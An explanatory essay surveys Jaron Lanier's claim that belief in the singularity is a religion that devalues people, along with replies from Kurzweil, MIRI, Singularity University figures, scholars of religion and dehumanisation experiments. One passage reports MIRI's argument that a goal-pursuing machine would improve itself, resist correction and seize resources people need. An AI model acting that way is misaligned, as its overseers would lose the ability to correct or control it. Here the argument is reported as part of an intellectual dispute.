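# Jaron Lanier's argument that belief in the singularity is a religion that devalues people

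## Jaron Lanier, the singularity and the texts of the dispute

Jaron Lanier is an American computer scientist, writer and musician, and a pioneer of virtual reality. Since 2000 he has argued that a kind of religion has grown up among technologists and that it teaches people to think less of themselves. Its central belief, as he describes it, is that machine intelligence will soon surpass human intelligence and change the world beyond present understanding. Believers call that moment the singularity, and those who think it likely and want to prepare for it or shape it are called singularitarians. Lanier's most compact statement of the argument is "The First Church of Robotics", an opinion piece in the *New York Times* of 9 August 2010. He had made the case at much greater length in 2000, and he was still making it in 2026.

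### Lanier's work

Lanier has spent his career in the industry he criticises. He ran VPL Research from 1984 to 1990, according to the Archive of Digital Art's *Jaron Lanier*. Microsoft's staff profile, *Jaron Lanier*, describes VPL as the first company to sell virtual reality products. His team there built the first virtual worlds that several people could enter together through head-mounted displays, and the first avatars, the figures that represent users in such worlds. From 1997 he led research on tele-immersion, which puts people in distant places into a shared simulated space. The project showed its first prototypes in 2000, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Jaron Lanier*.

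He has also worked on techniques that most people would call AI. From 1999 to 2002 he was chief scientist at Eyematic Interfaces. Its intellectual property and most of its team later went to Google. In *The Myth of AI*, Lanier (2014) recalled being chief scientist of the company that brought Google into face recognition, and said of that kind of work, "I love that stuff." He joined Microsoft in 2006 and is now Prime Unifying Scientist in the office of its chief technology officer. Several of the recent papers he lists on his website are about using large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, to build and animate virtual worlds on request.

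Lanier sees no contradiction here, because he separates AI as a set of techniques, which he wants people to study and improve, from AI as a story about creating a successor to humanity. "The mythology is the problem, not the algorithms," he said in 2014. A working face recogniser, such as the one he helped to make, therefore does not refute his argument. The distinction can also make his position hard to pin down, since by "AI" he may mean the programs or the story, and he conceded that the usual vocabulary gives no easy way to tell which.

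### Three versions of the singularity

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond the human level, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one. In *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, an online excerpt from his book *You Are Not a Gadget*, Lanier recalls that he first knew the idea as a dinner-table story told in the early 1980s by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In the story, robots build slightly better copies of themselves, and those copies build better copies in less time. People believe they are in control until one day the robots rule the Earth.

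Lanier noted that the story has many versions. Three matter for the dispute, and critics and defenders have often had different ones in mind.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of early text-recognition software and devices for the blind, forecasts the singularity from trends. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that by 2020, $1,000 would buy enough computing hardware to emulate a human brain. The software would take until about 2030, and much of it would come from studying and copying how the brain's several hundred regions work. The singularity, which he defined there as the time when nonbiological intelligence dominates the biological kind, would follow in perhaps 2040 or 2050. In his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he settled on 2045. He expects new dangers along the way but regards the development as good on balance.

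The Singularity Institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in 2000 with the aim of speeding up the development of AI. It later turned to the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, which are its concern in this dispute. It argues that a very capable machine pursuing almost any goal would benefit from more resources, greater intelligence and protection against having its goal changed. Even without malice, a machine built only to calculate digits of pi would therefore have reason to improve itself, resist correction and turn everything within reach, including whatever people need to live, into computing equipment.

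This argument does not depend on a date. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) denied that the institute's case rested on Moore's law, the long-running trend of computing power getting exponentially cheaper. MIRI described its own range of dates for human-level AI as very wide. It also cited a survey in which the median estimate from leading AI scientists was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, and said that several of its own people leaned later than that.

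Outsiders could understandably confuse the two, because Kurzweil and the institute's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had helped start the same annual conference, the Singularity Summit, in 2006. But the institute did not share all the hopes of the movement around it. In October 2010 its media director, Michael Anissimov, published a long rebuke to transhumanists (people who hope to overcome human biological limits through technology) for waiting on technology to solve every problem, as Weird Things' *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd* (2010) reported.

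The version in Lanier's op-ed is stranger than either. Connor (2010), a blogger who quoted the op-ed the day it came out, gives the key passage, which says that one day "the Internet will suddenly coalesce into a super-intelligent A.I." Lanier's book of the same year also mentions the internet waking up, but only as one of several variants. In the op-ed, he associated the idea with Singularity University and said that many influential technologists treated such ideas as guiding principles, not just as an amusement.

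Singularity University was a new Silicon Valley school with powerful backers. NASA (2009) dates its founding to 20 September 2008 and names among its founders Kurzweil, the space entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, and Pete Worden, the director of NASA's Ames Research Center, where the school had its campus. Diamandis, in HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), listed Google and the investment firm ePlanet Ventures as corporate founders. Although called a university, it opened in June 2009 with a nine-week graduate-level summer course on technologies that its founders considered to be accelerating exponentially, and its stated purpose was to prepare leaders for "humanity's grand challenges", according to SpaceRef's *Singularity University Launches at NASA Ames Campus* (2009). The subjects included policy, law, ethics and finance. The waking internet was therefore Lanier's account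 of the school's culture, not its advertised doctrine. He may still have been right about what people there believed, since a syllabus is poor evidence of private conviction.

Kurzweil expects machine intelligence to come through brain research, and MIRI's argument is about a machine that pursues a goal. Neither depends on the internet coming to life by itself, so finding that idea absurd is not a reason to reject Kurzweil's forecast or MIRI's warning. Confusing these positions can also help their defenders. When MIRI answers that it never relied on exponential trends, it defends its own argument but not Kurzweil's forecast.

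### The six beliefs

Lanier's fullest account of what he opposes is still his first. Lanier (2000), in *One Half a Manifesto*, gave the name "cybernetic totalism" to a set of beliefs that treat information processing as the full account of people and reality. He took care to exempt cybernetics itself, the study of feedback and control that the mathematician Norbert Wiener founded. Wiener had found a great metaphor, in Lanier's view, and the totalists had made it the only one. He offered what he called a partial list of their beliefs:

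1. The deepest understanding of anything real comes from treating it as a pattern of information.
2. A person is a pattern of this kind and nothing else.
3. Subjective experience does not exist, or is a side effect of no importance.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is the single best description of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their quantity.
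6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon overwhelm people and everything else. After that moment, which might come in about 2020, being human will be impossible or very different from anything we can now know.

Lanier wrote that the first five "must precede acceptance" of the last. His reasoning, pieced together from the essay, begins with the belief that people are patterns of information. If they are, a computer can in principle hold any pattern that a person does, and if experience counts for nothing, a person has nothing else for the computer to lack. A machine could then equal a human being, but somebody would still have to write the software, and Lanier thought humans had given "absolutely no evidence" that they could. For the totalists, Darwin's theory solves this problem, because evolution produced intelligent creatures without a designer, and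 software might likewise evolve intelligence without a programmer who understands it. If the faster hardware predicted by Moore's law also brings better software, the process needs only a little time.

Lanier thought the logic was strong enough to embarrass people who followed it only partway. He said the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett had stated the underlying world view most sharply, yet he could not imagine either of them speculating about whether tiny robots would take over the planet within twenty years. He wondered whether they saw a flaw that the prophets had missed, and suggested that the prophets had confused ideal computers, which exist in theory, with real ones, which crash. He asked readers to judge this technical objection separately from his "admittedly provocative" views on the first five beliefs. That is fair, because a reader can think that minds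 are computations and still doubt that anyone will program one soon, or share Lanier's reverence for experience and still find his view of software too gloomy.

The first five items on Lanier's list do not hold up well as premises that every believer needs. Kurzweil, whom Lanier named as a leading prophet, wrote in his reply that he agreed with Lanier about subjective experience and regarded consciousness as the most important question about what exists. He also denied that anyone would get human-level intelligence just by setting up a huge evolutionary program and waiting, yet he still forecast the singularity. MIRI does not rely on Moore's law, but it also gives up the early date, as Lanier's reasoning would predict. Lanier himself warned that his opponents did not all think alike. The list better describes a temperament common among his colleagues, which may be enough to support a claim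 about culture but not a claim that the forecast is false.

### The texts and the replies to them

Edge, a website where the literary agent John Brockman publishes essays by scientists and technologists, dates *One Half a Manifesto* to 10 November 2000. It must have circulated earlier, because Kurzweil cites a comment on it by the roboticist Rodney Brooks from 25 September. Thirteen people responded on the site, among them Brooks, Dennett, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the writer Kevin Kelly. Lanier answered them and added a postscript about Kurzweil after the two gave consecutive talks at a technology event.

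Kurzweil replied at length to the essay and the postscript on 29 July 2001. His reply remains the most detailed response to Lanier from any singularitarian, but it came nine years before the op-ed and so cannot be a rebuttal of it. Kurzweil also corrected Lanier for dating the great change to about 2020, which Kurzweil considered only the year when cheap hardware would be ready.

Lanier's next widely read manifesto, in 2006, attacked what he called "digital Maoism", the faith in collective wisdom that he saw in Wikipedia. *Jaron Lanier*, a Los Angeles Times profile, treats his first book, *You Are Not a Gadget*, as an extension of that attack. In the book, published in early 2010, Lanier revived the term "cybernetic totalism" and compared the singularity with the Rapture, the moment in American evangelical belief when the faithful will suddenly vanish to heaven.

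"The First Church of Robotics" followed in August. Litwin Books' *Jaron Lanier Op-Ed on AI* accurately called it a brief return to ideas from the book. The op-ed made the charge of religion most directly, describing "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture", a line that The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* quotes. Much of the piece, though, was about people. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Jaron Lanier* (2010), a comment from the same day, noted his worry that those who come to think of computers as people will also come to think of people as computers. Neither Kurzweil nor the Singularity Institute seems to have published a reply to the op-ed itself, so the singularitarian response has to come from replies to other texts.

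In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier applied the argument to money. Lucas's review, *Xanadu as Phalanstery*, describes the book as an extension of the earlier one, with roughly two thirds on what is wrong with the digital economy and the final third on an alternative. Lanier mainly blames "siren servers", the giant computer networks that profit from data they do not pay for.

"The Myth of AI" dates from 14 November 2014 and began as an hour of uninterrupted talk by Lanier. He was reacting to news reports that the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk considered AI a threat to human existence. Brockman, who recorded him, linked the subject to *Superintelligence*, a new book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and invited comments. The commenters included Diamandis, Brooks, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Stuart Russell.

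MIRI's reply came four days later. Nearly all of it addresses three contributors other than Lanier: Pinker, Kelly and the physicist Lee Smolin. An aside responds to Lanier's argument that if cheap killer drones ever spread, the danger would lie in the drones, and it would hardly matter whether software or teenagers were directing them. MIRI compared this to saying that humans rule the planet because of their limbs and not their intelligence. Russell also wrote a further reply to the critics in that discussion, and Muehlhauser lists it among answers to sceptics of AI risk.

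In the later texts, Lanier's target changes more than his argument. Carrigan (2018), in *The (creepy) spirit of digital capitalism*, quotes him making the Rapture comparison again, this time in an attack on social media companies. His essay "There Is No A.I." appeared in the *New Yorker* on 20 April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release made language models famous. According to the magazine's summary, as given in Microsoft's research catalogue, people can control the new technology but must first stop mythologising it. Lanier's website links to two responses, by Connie Loizos in *TechCrunch* and Derek Robertson in *Politico*. He has not softened his position since. After he appeared on a popular science podcast in June 2026, Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, judged that his ideas had become more prescient with age.

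Lanier makes three claims throughout these texts. Each needs different evidence and could be true even if the other two were false. He says that belief in the singularity is religious, based on what believers hope for and how they hold to it. He says that the belief harms people because it lowers their standing relative to machines and hides work they should be paid for. He also says that the forecast is technically wrong because software does not improve the way believers expect.

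## Why Lanier calls belief in the singularity a religion, and the replies

Lanier introduces the word "religion" late in the op-ed, through a discussion of death. He asks why engineers so often present their results as if they had created life. He attributes this partly to showmanship and partly to computer scientists being "as terrified by the human condition as anyone else" and wanting a way of thinking that gives them an answer to death.

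### From the fear of death to a new religion

In the story Lanier attributed to Singularity University, the internet becomes a superintelligence. Some believers expect it to kill everyone. Others expect it to digitise people, as Google was then digitising old books, so that they can live forever as algorithms inside a global brain. This would be a form of uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer. Lanier objected that nobody can count on the invention of a "soul-detecting sensor" to verify that the person's consciousness had been transferred. No such sensor exists, and no instrument can even read the contents of a brain. Anyone who expects to survive uploading must therefore take it on faith, and Lanier concluded that engineers who share this faith have made a new religion.

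In an earlier essay, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier vs. Machine Intelligence*, Lanier named the roboticist Hans Moravec as a researcher who openly hoped to avoid death by transferring the human brain into a machine. If people can become machines they need not die, Lanier wrote, "but only if we believe in machine consciousness." The op-ed does not state this premise. Someone who hopes to live on as software has a reason, unrelated to evidence, to believe that software can be conscious.

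Lanier's op-ed combines three distinct claims. He says that belief in the singularity does for engineers what religion does for other people, that they hold it without adequate evidence, and that they should keep it out of their work. Either of the first two claims could be true without the other, since a belief can console a community and be well supported, or be groundless and held by only one person. Whether engineers should keep the belief out of their work depends on how it affects their engineering.

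### What no instrument can confirm

Kurzweil, Lanier's most prominent opponent, had largely agreed with him about consciousness nine years earlier. In his 2001 reply to Lanier, Kurzweil wrote that no conceivable device could definitively detect subjective experience unless its makers built philosophical assumptions into it. Researchers can match brain activity to people's reports of what they feel, but they cannot observe the feeling. Since science cannot settle the matter, Kurzweil left a role for "philosophy, which we sometimes call religion". He repeated the passage almost word for word in *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, but left out the clause about religion.

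In that book, he also raised a doubt about uploading that is sharper than any in the op-ed. Suppose that someone scans Kurzweil in his sleep, builds a perfect copy, and tells him in the morning that his old body and brain are no longer needed. He would object, because even if the copy had all his memories and might convince everyone who knew him, he would still die when the original was destroyed. He then imagined surgeons replacing his brain one small part at a time. He seems to survive each operation, yet the result is the same artificial Kurzweil as in the first case, with no original left. Kurzweil did not resolve the puzzle. He kept his view that a person is a pattern that persists through time, and admitted that it raises dilemmas.

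Both sides therefore agree that no instrument can detect consciousness. That includes consciousness in other people, so if every belief about consciousness that can't be checked by measurement is religious, then so is the belief that other people have feelings. Lanier partly accepts this. He wrote that all thoughts about consciousness are bound up "equally in faith", and he has admitted that his own refusal to treat computers as objects of moral concern rests on faith.

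But "equally" goes too far. People have good, though not conclusive, grounds for thinking their neighbours are conscious, since they have the same kind of brain and came by it in the same way. An upload would behave like the person but lack the biology, and it would report a successful transfer whether or not it felt anything. Lanier's argument is strong against the hope of surviving as an upload, because believing that report takes more faith than believing a neighbour is conscious, and anyone who gave up a living body would be staking their life on it.

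The argument does not have the same force against a forecast of what machines will do, because people can test whether a program translates a contract or designs a better program without knowing whether it feels anything. Kurzweil attached prices and dates to his predictions, so anyone can check them when the time comes. MIRI's case for danger does not require a conscious machine. A machine could surpass humans at every task and have no inner life. The forecast would then be right, but the hope of living on inside such a machine would be mistaken.

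The fear of death does not make a forecast false either. A patient who longs for a cure may put money into a drug that works, and the clinical trial will show whether it does. But the longing does justify closer checking, especially of judgements that leave room for wishful thinking, such as dates. Two months before the op-ed, Singularity University's chief executive, Salim Ismail, responded to an earlier *New York Times* feature on the school. In *The New York Times explained*, Ismail (2010) acknowledged that some people believe in a better future simply because they like the idea. But he argued that even if the changes the school studied were improbable, their effects would be so dramatic that somebody ought to study them. That is a fair reason to run a course, and accepting it requires no faith. However, it does not make the changes any more likely, and it gives little support to someone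 who is counting on never dying.

### The Rapture and the feared deity

Lanier also compared the singularity with the Rapture in *You Are Not a Gadget*. In a passage quoted by The Fortnightly Review (2010), he wrote that the two have one thing in common: "they can never be verified by the living." He had two versions of the singularity in mind, neither of which would leave a living person to say what had happened. In one, people die in the flesh and remain conscious inside a computer. In the other, they vanish in an imperceptible instant before a new super-consciousness takes over the Earth.

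The comparison fits those two versions but not Kurzweil's, because he dates the singularity to 2045 and many people should be alive then to see whether it happens.

Four years later, in "The Myth of AI", Lanier drew the parallel differently. He said there was a decades-old social pattern in which technically minded people reject traditional religion, try to replace it with something more scientific, and end up re-creating the old superstitions. In his account, they expect a threshold, which he likened to an end of days, after which a new kind of being will soon hold supreme power. People might pray to this being or try to influence it, but it will run the world and they should live in "terrified awe" of it. Lanier said this resembles only one superstitious idea of divinity.

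This version also covers people whom the argument from death leaves out. Someone who expects a superintelligence to kill everyone gets no consolation from that belief, so a wish for immortality cannot explain it. Lanier was responding to such fears in 2014, and he treated those who held them and those who welcomed superintelligence as sharing one mythology.

A belief's resemblance to religion is weak evidence that it is mistaken. Warnings of nuclear war also describe a threshold, a last day and an overwhelming power, but whether they are sound depends on warheads and politics. The alarmed figures Lanier had in mind also behaved unlike worshippers, because they wanted people to stop the machines.

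### How far the belief works as a religion

Kurzweil provides the best evidence that belief in the singularity can serve as a religion. In 2001 he called the progress of evolution, in which he includes technology, "a spiritual direction". He argued that it moves towards greater intelligence, creativity, beauty and love, qualities that people have described God as having without limit.

Kurzweil went further in his books, and Cannon (2014) collected the passages in *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis*. In one exchange from *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that "we need a new religion". He argues that the old ones mainly served to rationalise death, since until recently people could do little else about it. The new one would keep traditional religion's respect for human consciousness and add the importance that the arts and sciences give to knowledge. He says it has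 no God yet, but he expects the universe to "wake up" once intelligence has saturated its matter and energy, which is about as close to God as he can imagine.

No one alive today can measure anything that bears on Kurzweil's prediction that the universe will wake up. In *Appendix L*, Bess compares Kurzweil to the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin and concludes that such cosmic visions rest on faith and cannot be verified or falsified. This seems right for the waking universe, but it does not follow that the same is true of Kurzweil's forecast about the price of computing, which appears in the same book.

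Some passages in Cannon's collection use religious words without a religious meaning. One mentions "God parameters", an engineers' name for settings, such as the mutation rate, in programs that imitate evolution. Elsewhere Kurzweil gives spiritual words a material meaning. For example, he says that random strokes of paint "transcend" their material when an artist arranges them into a picture.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil wrote that being a singularitarian was a matter of understanding rather than faith. He granted that awaiting the singularity looks like awaiting the transformations that religions promise, but said he had reached his view in a practical way, while trying to time his inventions to the market. Readers cannot check his account of his own motives. He and Lanier may both be right, since a person can start by studying computer prices and come to hold a religious belief.

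It is harder to say how many others share the theology. Lanier wrote that Singularity University "preaches" its story, and the school's friends disputed that word. On the day the op-ed appeared, the programmer and blogger Malcolm Pollack, a friend of Ismail's, called the description unfair. In *New Emperor, Still No Clothes*, Pollack (2010) wrote that the school brought bright people of different backgrounds together for a few weeks to work on difficult, practical problems. Two days later, someone evidently involved in running the school thanked him in the comments and said he had "rather nailed it".

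Although Pollack defended the school, he conceded that Lanier was right about the longing for transcendence. Technologists were nearly all "godless heathens", he wrote, but still could not help yearning for it. He thought that for people who had grown up on science fiction instead of the Bible, salvation made by humans was the only kind available.

That exchange seems to be the closest thing to a surviving reply from Singularity University. Kurzweil's news site published an extract from the op-ed the next day without comment, in The Kurzweil Library's *The First Church of Robotics* (2010). Anissimov seems not to have answered it either, though his rebuke to transhumanists that October suggests he saw something similar among his allies. Weird Things reported that he advised people who were taking large quantities of supplements and waiting to become immortal to exercise or go for a hike, and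 to sign up for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) if they wanted to.

Other supporters rejected the label outright. In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, a writer using the name Singularity Utopia (2011) called the singularity "the opposite of religion", because it replaces faith in supernatural powers with confidence in human ones. This objection works only if religion must involve the supernatural. Lanier did not rely on that definition. He was describing a hope that responds to death and goes beyond the evidence, and people can place such a hope in engineers.

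### What scholars of religion have found

The historian David Noble would have disputed that opposition between human skill and religion. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), he traced Western enthusiasm for technology back to the Middle Ages, when some Christian thinkers came to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection humanity had lost in the Fall. He followed the idea forward to space flight, AI and genetic engineering. The blog *The Frailest Thing* applied Noble's history to the op-ed and observed that Lanier's new religion is much older than he imagines. Lanier describes engineers who reject religion and then reinvent it by accident, but on Noble's account they inherited it, including its confidence in human ability.

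Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, uses the term "Apocalyptic AI" for popular writing on robotics and AI that repeats the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought. He compared the popular books of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient apocalypses, and he also spent time with roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University and with users of the virtual world Second Life. In both the ancient and the modern texts he found discontent with the present world and the limits of the body, the expectation of a radically new world, and the promise that people will be remade to live in it, with glorified bodies in the ancient texts and minds free of biology in the modern ones. Geraci's work supports Lanier's comparison much better than Lanier's own sketch of Singularity University does, because Geraci works from texts that anyone can read.

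More recently, the anthropologist Beth Singler studied Twitter posts in which ordinary people said they had been "blessed by the algorithm", for instance when a social network showed their work to a large audience or when they got an empty row on an aeroplane. She argues that such phrases reflect a wider habit of thinking about AI in implicitly religious terms, and that they count against the old assumption that technological progress makes people secular. Her evidence shows how far this language has spread, but the people who use it may have no opinion about the singularity.

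Research like this can establish where an idea came from, what form it takes and why people find it attractive. Geraci's findings are strongest for the authors he read, who were among the most hopeful in the field, and they are weaker evidence about engineers who have never read those books. None of these methods can test the predictions, though. Comparing Kurzweil with the Book of Revelation cannot show whether anyone will scan a brain in enough detail to copy it.

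### Faith at work

Two years before the op-ed, Lanier had put the charge to Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute, in a video debate of nearly 85 minutes on the website Bloggingheads. According to *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), the two discussed whether people are machines and what purpose an explanation of consciousness would serve. Lanier attacked modern IQ tests, and Yudkowsky defended what the programme called the "ideology" of AI research. They also discussed Clippy, the animated paperclip that interrupted users of Microsoft Office, as a pure expression of AI culture.

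The blogger Randall Reetz, who watched the recording, summarised Lanier's main criticism in *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off* (2009). By his account, Lanier considered AI believers "religious" because they wanted so much to escape death, and were so sure in advance that they could build a self-improving intelligence, that they could no longer investigate or engineer objectively. Reetz thought Lanier was the more religious of the two, for treating consciousness as something special to humans or to biology, and was surprised that Yudkowsky never said so. Yudkowsky later regretted that the conversation had become more of an interview than a dialogue and said he had been too reluctant to interrupt, which made the debate a poor test of Lanier's charge.

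Lanier's claim to Yudkowsky was about the quality of people's work, and he used a comparison in the op-ed to explain it. An engineer who refused to believe in general relativity could not build a satellite navigation system. Lanier refuses to believe that computers are a new form of life, yet he had still made progress on programs that recognise faces. He concluded that the engineering does not depend on the belief. IBM had just unveiled a machine built to play the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and he suggested that the company could have presented the same technology as a new kind of search engine, earned as much credit, and taught the public more about its uses.

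The comparison shows that people can build useful AI without the mythology, but not that the mythology harms those who believe it. As evidence of harm, Lanier pointed in 2014 to the "AI winters", periods when researchers had promised too much, funders lost patience, start-ups collapsed and careers ended. The damage was real, but it is doubtful that religious belief caused it. Companies overpromise in many industries where people hold no such beliefs, and a researcher may exaggerate simply to win a grant.

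He had another reason for keeping faith out of engineering. He argued in the op-ed that much of the world's rancour comes from the boundary between religion and modernity, and that technologists will make it worse if they tell people to wait politely while their souls become obsolete. He asked, without giving evidence either way, whether people might be more comfortable with modern life if engineers presented technology without "metaphysical baggage".

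Lincoln Cannon, who collected Kurzweil's religious passages, objects to the assumption that religion taints whatever is associated with it. He was then president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, though he did not necessarily count himself a singularitarian. His *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology* (2011) answers Matthew Bailey, a writer for *H+ Magazine*, not Lanier. Bailey had warned that describing the singularity in religious terms encourages people to take it less seriously. Cannon agreed that the singularity is not in itself a religion, but replied that nothing is more motivating than religion for people who feel its weight. He rejected blind faith and defended a trust that reflects both how little people know and how much they can do to shape the future. Someone with that kind of faith would work to reduce the risks instead of waiting to be saved.

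Lanier does not despise religion. He said in 2014 that he loved many religious people, and that traditional religion contained great art and interesting thought, which people should learn to separate from its self-defeating parts. In this dispute, though, people on both sides have used "religious" as a put-down. When Anissimov criticised a blog run by the journal The New Atlantis, one of its writers complained that it was intellectually lazy of him to label an argument "religious".

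Geraci wants the mixture of religious and technical claims in popular science books to be clear and open to public and scientific debate, which is more practical than banning it. Engineers can hardly give up the hopes that drew them into the field, but they can say which parts of a forecast rest on measurements and which on hope. Readers can already make this distinction in Kurzweil's 2001 reply. They can check his prediction about computers in 2020 against a price list, but they have no comparable way to check his belief that evolution is moving towards God.

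## How the belief is said to lower people's standing and pay

Lanier objects to the belief partly because he thinks it affects everyone who uses the believers' software, not only the believers. In his account, people who mistake machines for minds come to expect less of themselves. They also stop noticing the human work that goes into the machines, so nobody pays for it.

### The two-sided Turing test

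In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine. If the judge cannot tell which is which, the machine passes. Lanier objected in his 2000 essay that a machine could pass either because it has risen to the human level or because the human has become "less intelligent, less human-like".

Lanier thought small versions of the Turing test took place every day, and he gave credit scores as an example. American lenders rely on programs that rate people by their financial records. People learn what the programs reward and borrow money they do not need, just to build the right kind of record. Their scores rise, and the program seems to have judged them well. In doing this, Lanier wrote, we "make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart". He added that Americans kept trusting the scores through an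 epidemic of personal bankruptcies at a time of very low unemployment.

Borrowers who adapt to a program can make it look smarter than it is, but they are not being stupid. Someone who takes out a loan they don't need to get a cheaper mortgage later has understood the program well, and goes along with it because the lender can refuse them. Nobody mistakes the software for a person, either. The borrower has lost some money and freedom, but it would take further evidence to show that they think less of themselves.

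Kurzweil denied that any machine had yet passed the Turing test. He had served on the prize committee of the annual contest that Lanier mentioned, and he pointed out that the contest restricted conversations to particular subjects, whereas Turing had imagined unrestricted talk.

Lanier also argued that, whether or not machines can think, people who believe in AI put up with bad software because they are looking ahead to what it will become. He complained about the features of Microsoft Word that guessed what a user wanted to type. Almost everyone he asked hated them, and he never met a Microsoft engineer who could switch them off completely on his computer.

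### Credit and responsibility

In the op-ed, Lanier also objected to crediting a machine with human thought. Clay Shirky, a professor at New York University, had suggested that when people do even something as minor as relaying a message on Twitter, real thought and creativity take place on a grand scale within a global brain. On this view, the network does the thinking while people do the machine-like work of copying. Lanier called this "a devaluation of human thought".

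Shirky's idea need not demean anyone. Scientists often reach results together that none could have reached alone, and saying so does not belittle them. Lanier's complaint is fair when praise for the group stops people from asking who contributed what. The Weird Things blogger, replying to another essay Lanier wrote on this theme, argued in *jaron lanier vs. history and the singularitarians* that people use social media mainly to tell the world who they are. He added that transhumanists regard humans as special enough to start changing what nature gave them.

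Lanier's worry about Google's book scanning has held up better. The historian George Dyson had written that a Google engineer told him, "We are scanning them to be read by an A.I." Lanier feared that software made with that aim would break books into snippets in one big database and lose their authors' voices and perspectives. He admitted that nobody yet knew how the project would turn out. Companies have since trained language models on huge numbers of books, and a reader who gets good advice from one usually cannot tell which authors it came from.

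Lanier argued that treating programs as intelligent lets people avoid accountability. A bank can let a program judge a homeowner's credit risk, or a school can let one judge a student's progress, and no one has to answer for the result. He said the technology industry did not trust its own products this far, since no company would let an algorithm overrule Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, on the design of a new smartphone. He wanted people to check every conclusion a machine reaches, just as they look both ways before crossing on a green light.

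A recommendation system learns from choices that people made after seeing its earlier recommendations. Lanier argued in "The Myth of AI" that, without a group of people the system has never influenced, nobody can tell how far it measures users' tastes and how far it shapes them. This is a sound objection to judging such a system by its own records, though a company can get around it by withholding recommendations from some users and comparing the results.

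### The circle of empathy

Lanier imagined each person drawing a circle around themselves to explain what he thinks is at stake when people start to treat machines as fellow creatures. Inside the circle are the beings they think deserve empathy, respect and rights as approximate equals, and outside is everything they consider less important or less alive. He thought the engineers he was criticising wanted to put computers inside, at least eventually. Lanier left computers outside, ultimately on faith, though he also gave practical, aesthetic and political reasons.

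Kurzweil liked the phrase but used it to mean something else, the boundary of what a person counts as "me". His main objection still applies to Lanier's version. He asked whether Lanier would put neurons inside the circle. He said computers could already emulate a neuron, or even a substantial cluster of neurons, in great detail, and asked where along this progression Lanier could draw a firm line.

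Lanier could answer that the circle contains people and not their parts, since nobody owes respect to a single neuron. This doesn't settle the case Kurzweil imagines, in which surgeons gradually replace a patient's brain with emulated parts. Lanier would have to either accept a computer into the circle or say which replacement put the patient outside it. His practical reasons concern bad software and people who hide behind it, so they would not justify excluding a friend who had become such a patient. Kurzweil has a difficulty too, since on his own view nobody could show that the emulated patient still feels anything.

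Kurzweil also quoted Rodney Brooks's remark that Lanier was "a closet Searlean". The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rulebook to answer Chinese messages. The replies might convince people outside that the person knows Chinese, but the person would understand none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, and that brains understand because of their biology. Kurzweil thought Lanier and Searle both assumed what they were trying to prove.

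Brooks's comparison of Lanier with Searle has some merit. Lanier doubted that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater, because he thought a computer exists only for a culture that knows how to use it. Searle similarly argued that a physical process counts as computation only when someone interprets it that way. But Searle offered a proof, while Lanier said openly that his position went beyond what reason could settle, so he was not hiding an assumption.

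Most people seem to draw the circle roughly where Lanier does. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities, including AI systems. They judged ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, and they rated AI systems' ability to plan and act between that of inanimate objects and that of ants. But they held a self-driving Tesla about as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee. The participants were unlikely to mistake machines for feeling creatures, but their willingness to blame one is closer to Lanier's fear about accountability.

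### Experiments on how people see humanity

Lanier claims that people who see computers as people will come to see people as computers. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, tested a similar claim in five preregistered online experiments. They expected that a machine with apparent social and emotional abilities would seem more human. Since people still consider such a machine less human than a person, grouping the two together would lower their view of people. In the table, *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

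| Participants | What they saw or read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | A humanoid robot dancing, or the same robot doing parkour | Support for harsh working conditions, such as giving factory workers shakes for meals: 3.04 after the dancing and 2.64 after the parkour, out of 7 (*d* = 0.38) |
| 451 | The same films, with a description of the robot's abilities as either comparable to a person's or far beyond them | Dehumanisation of people: higher after the dancing if the abilities were comparable (*d* = 0.32), lower if they were extreme (*d* = −0.37) |
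| 651 | An AI therapist, an AI that diagnoses illness, or a program that analyses surveys | More dehumanisation after the therapist than after the survey program (*d* = 0.21); no significant difference between the diagnostic AI and the survey program |
| 280 | An article describing AI as good or bad at emotions | 65% against 52% chose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one after reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses |
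| 331 | A customer-service assistant that responds to emotions, or one that writes summaries | 37% against 50% gave a 25-cent bonus to a fund for service workers' mental health |

The effects are small, but a short film or a few paragraphs was enough to produce them. The results involving real money have other possible explanations. An article about impressive AI might make a technology company's gift card more appealing, and people who read about software that now soothes customers might think the human staff need less help.

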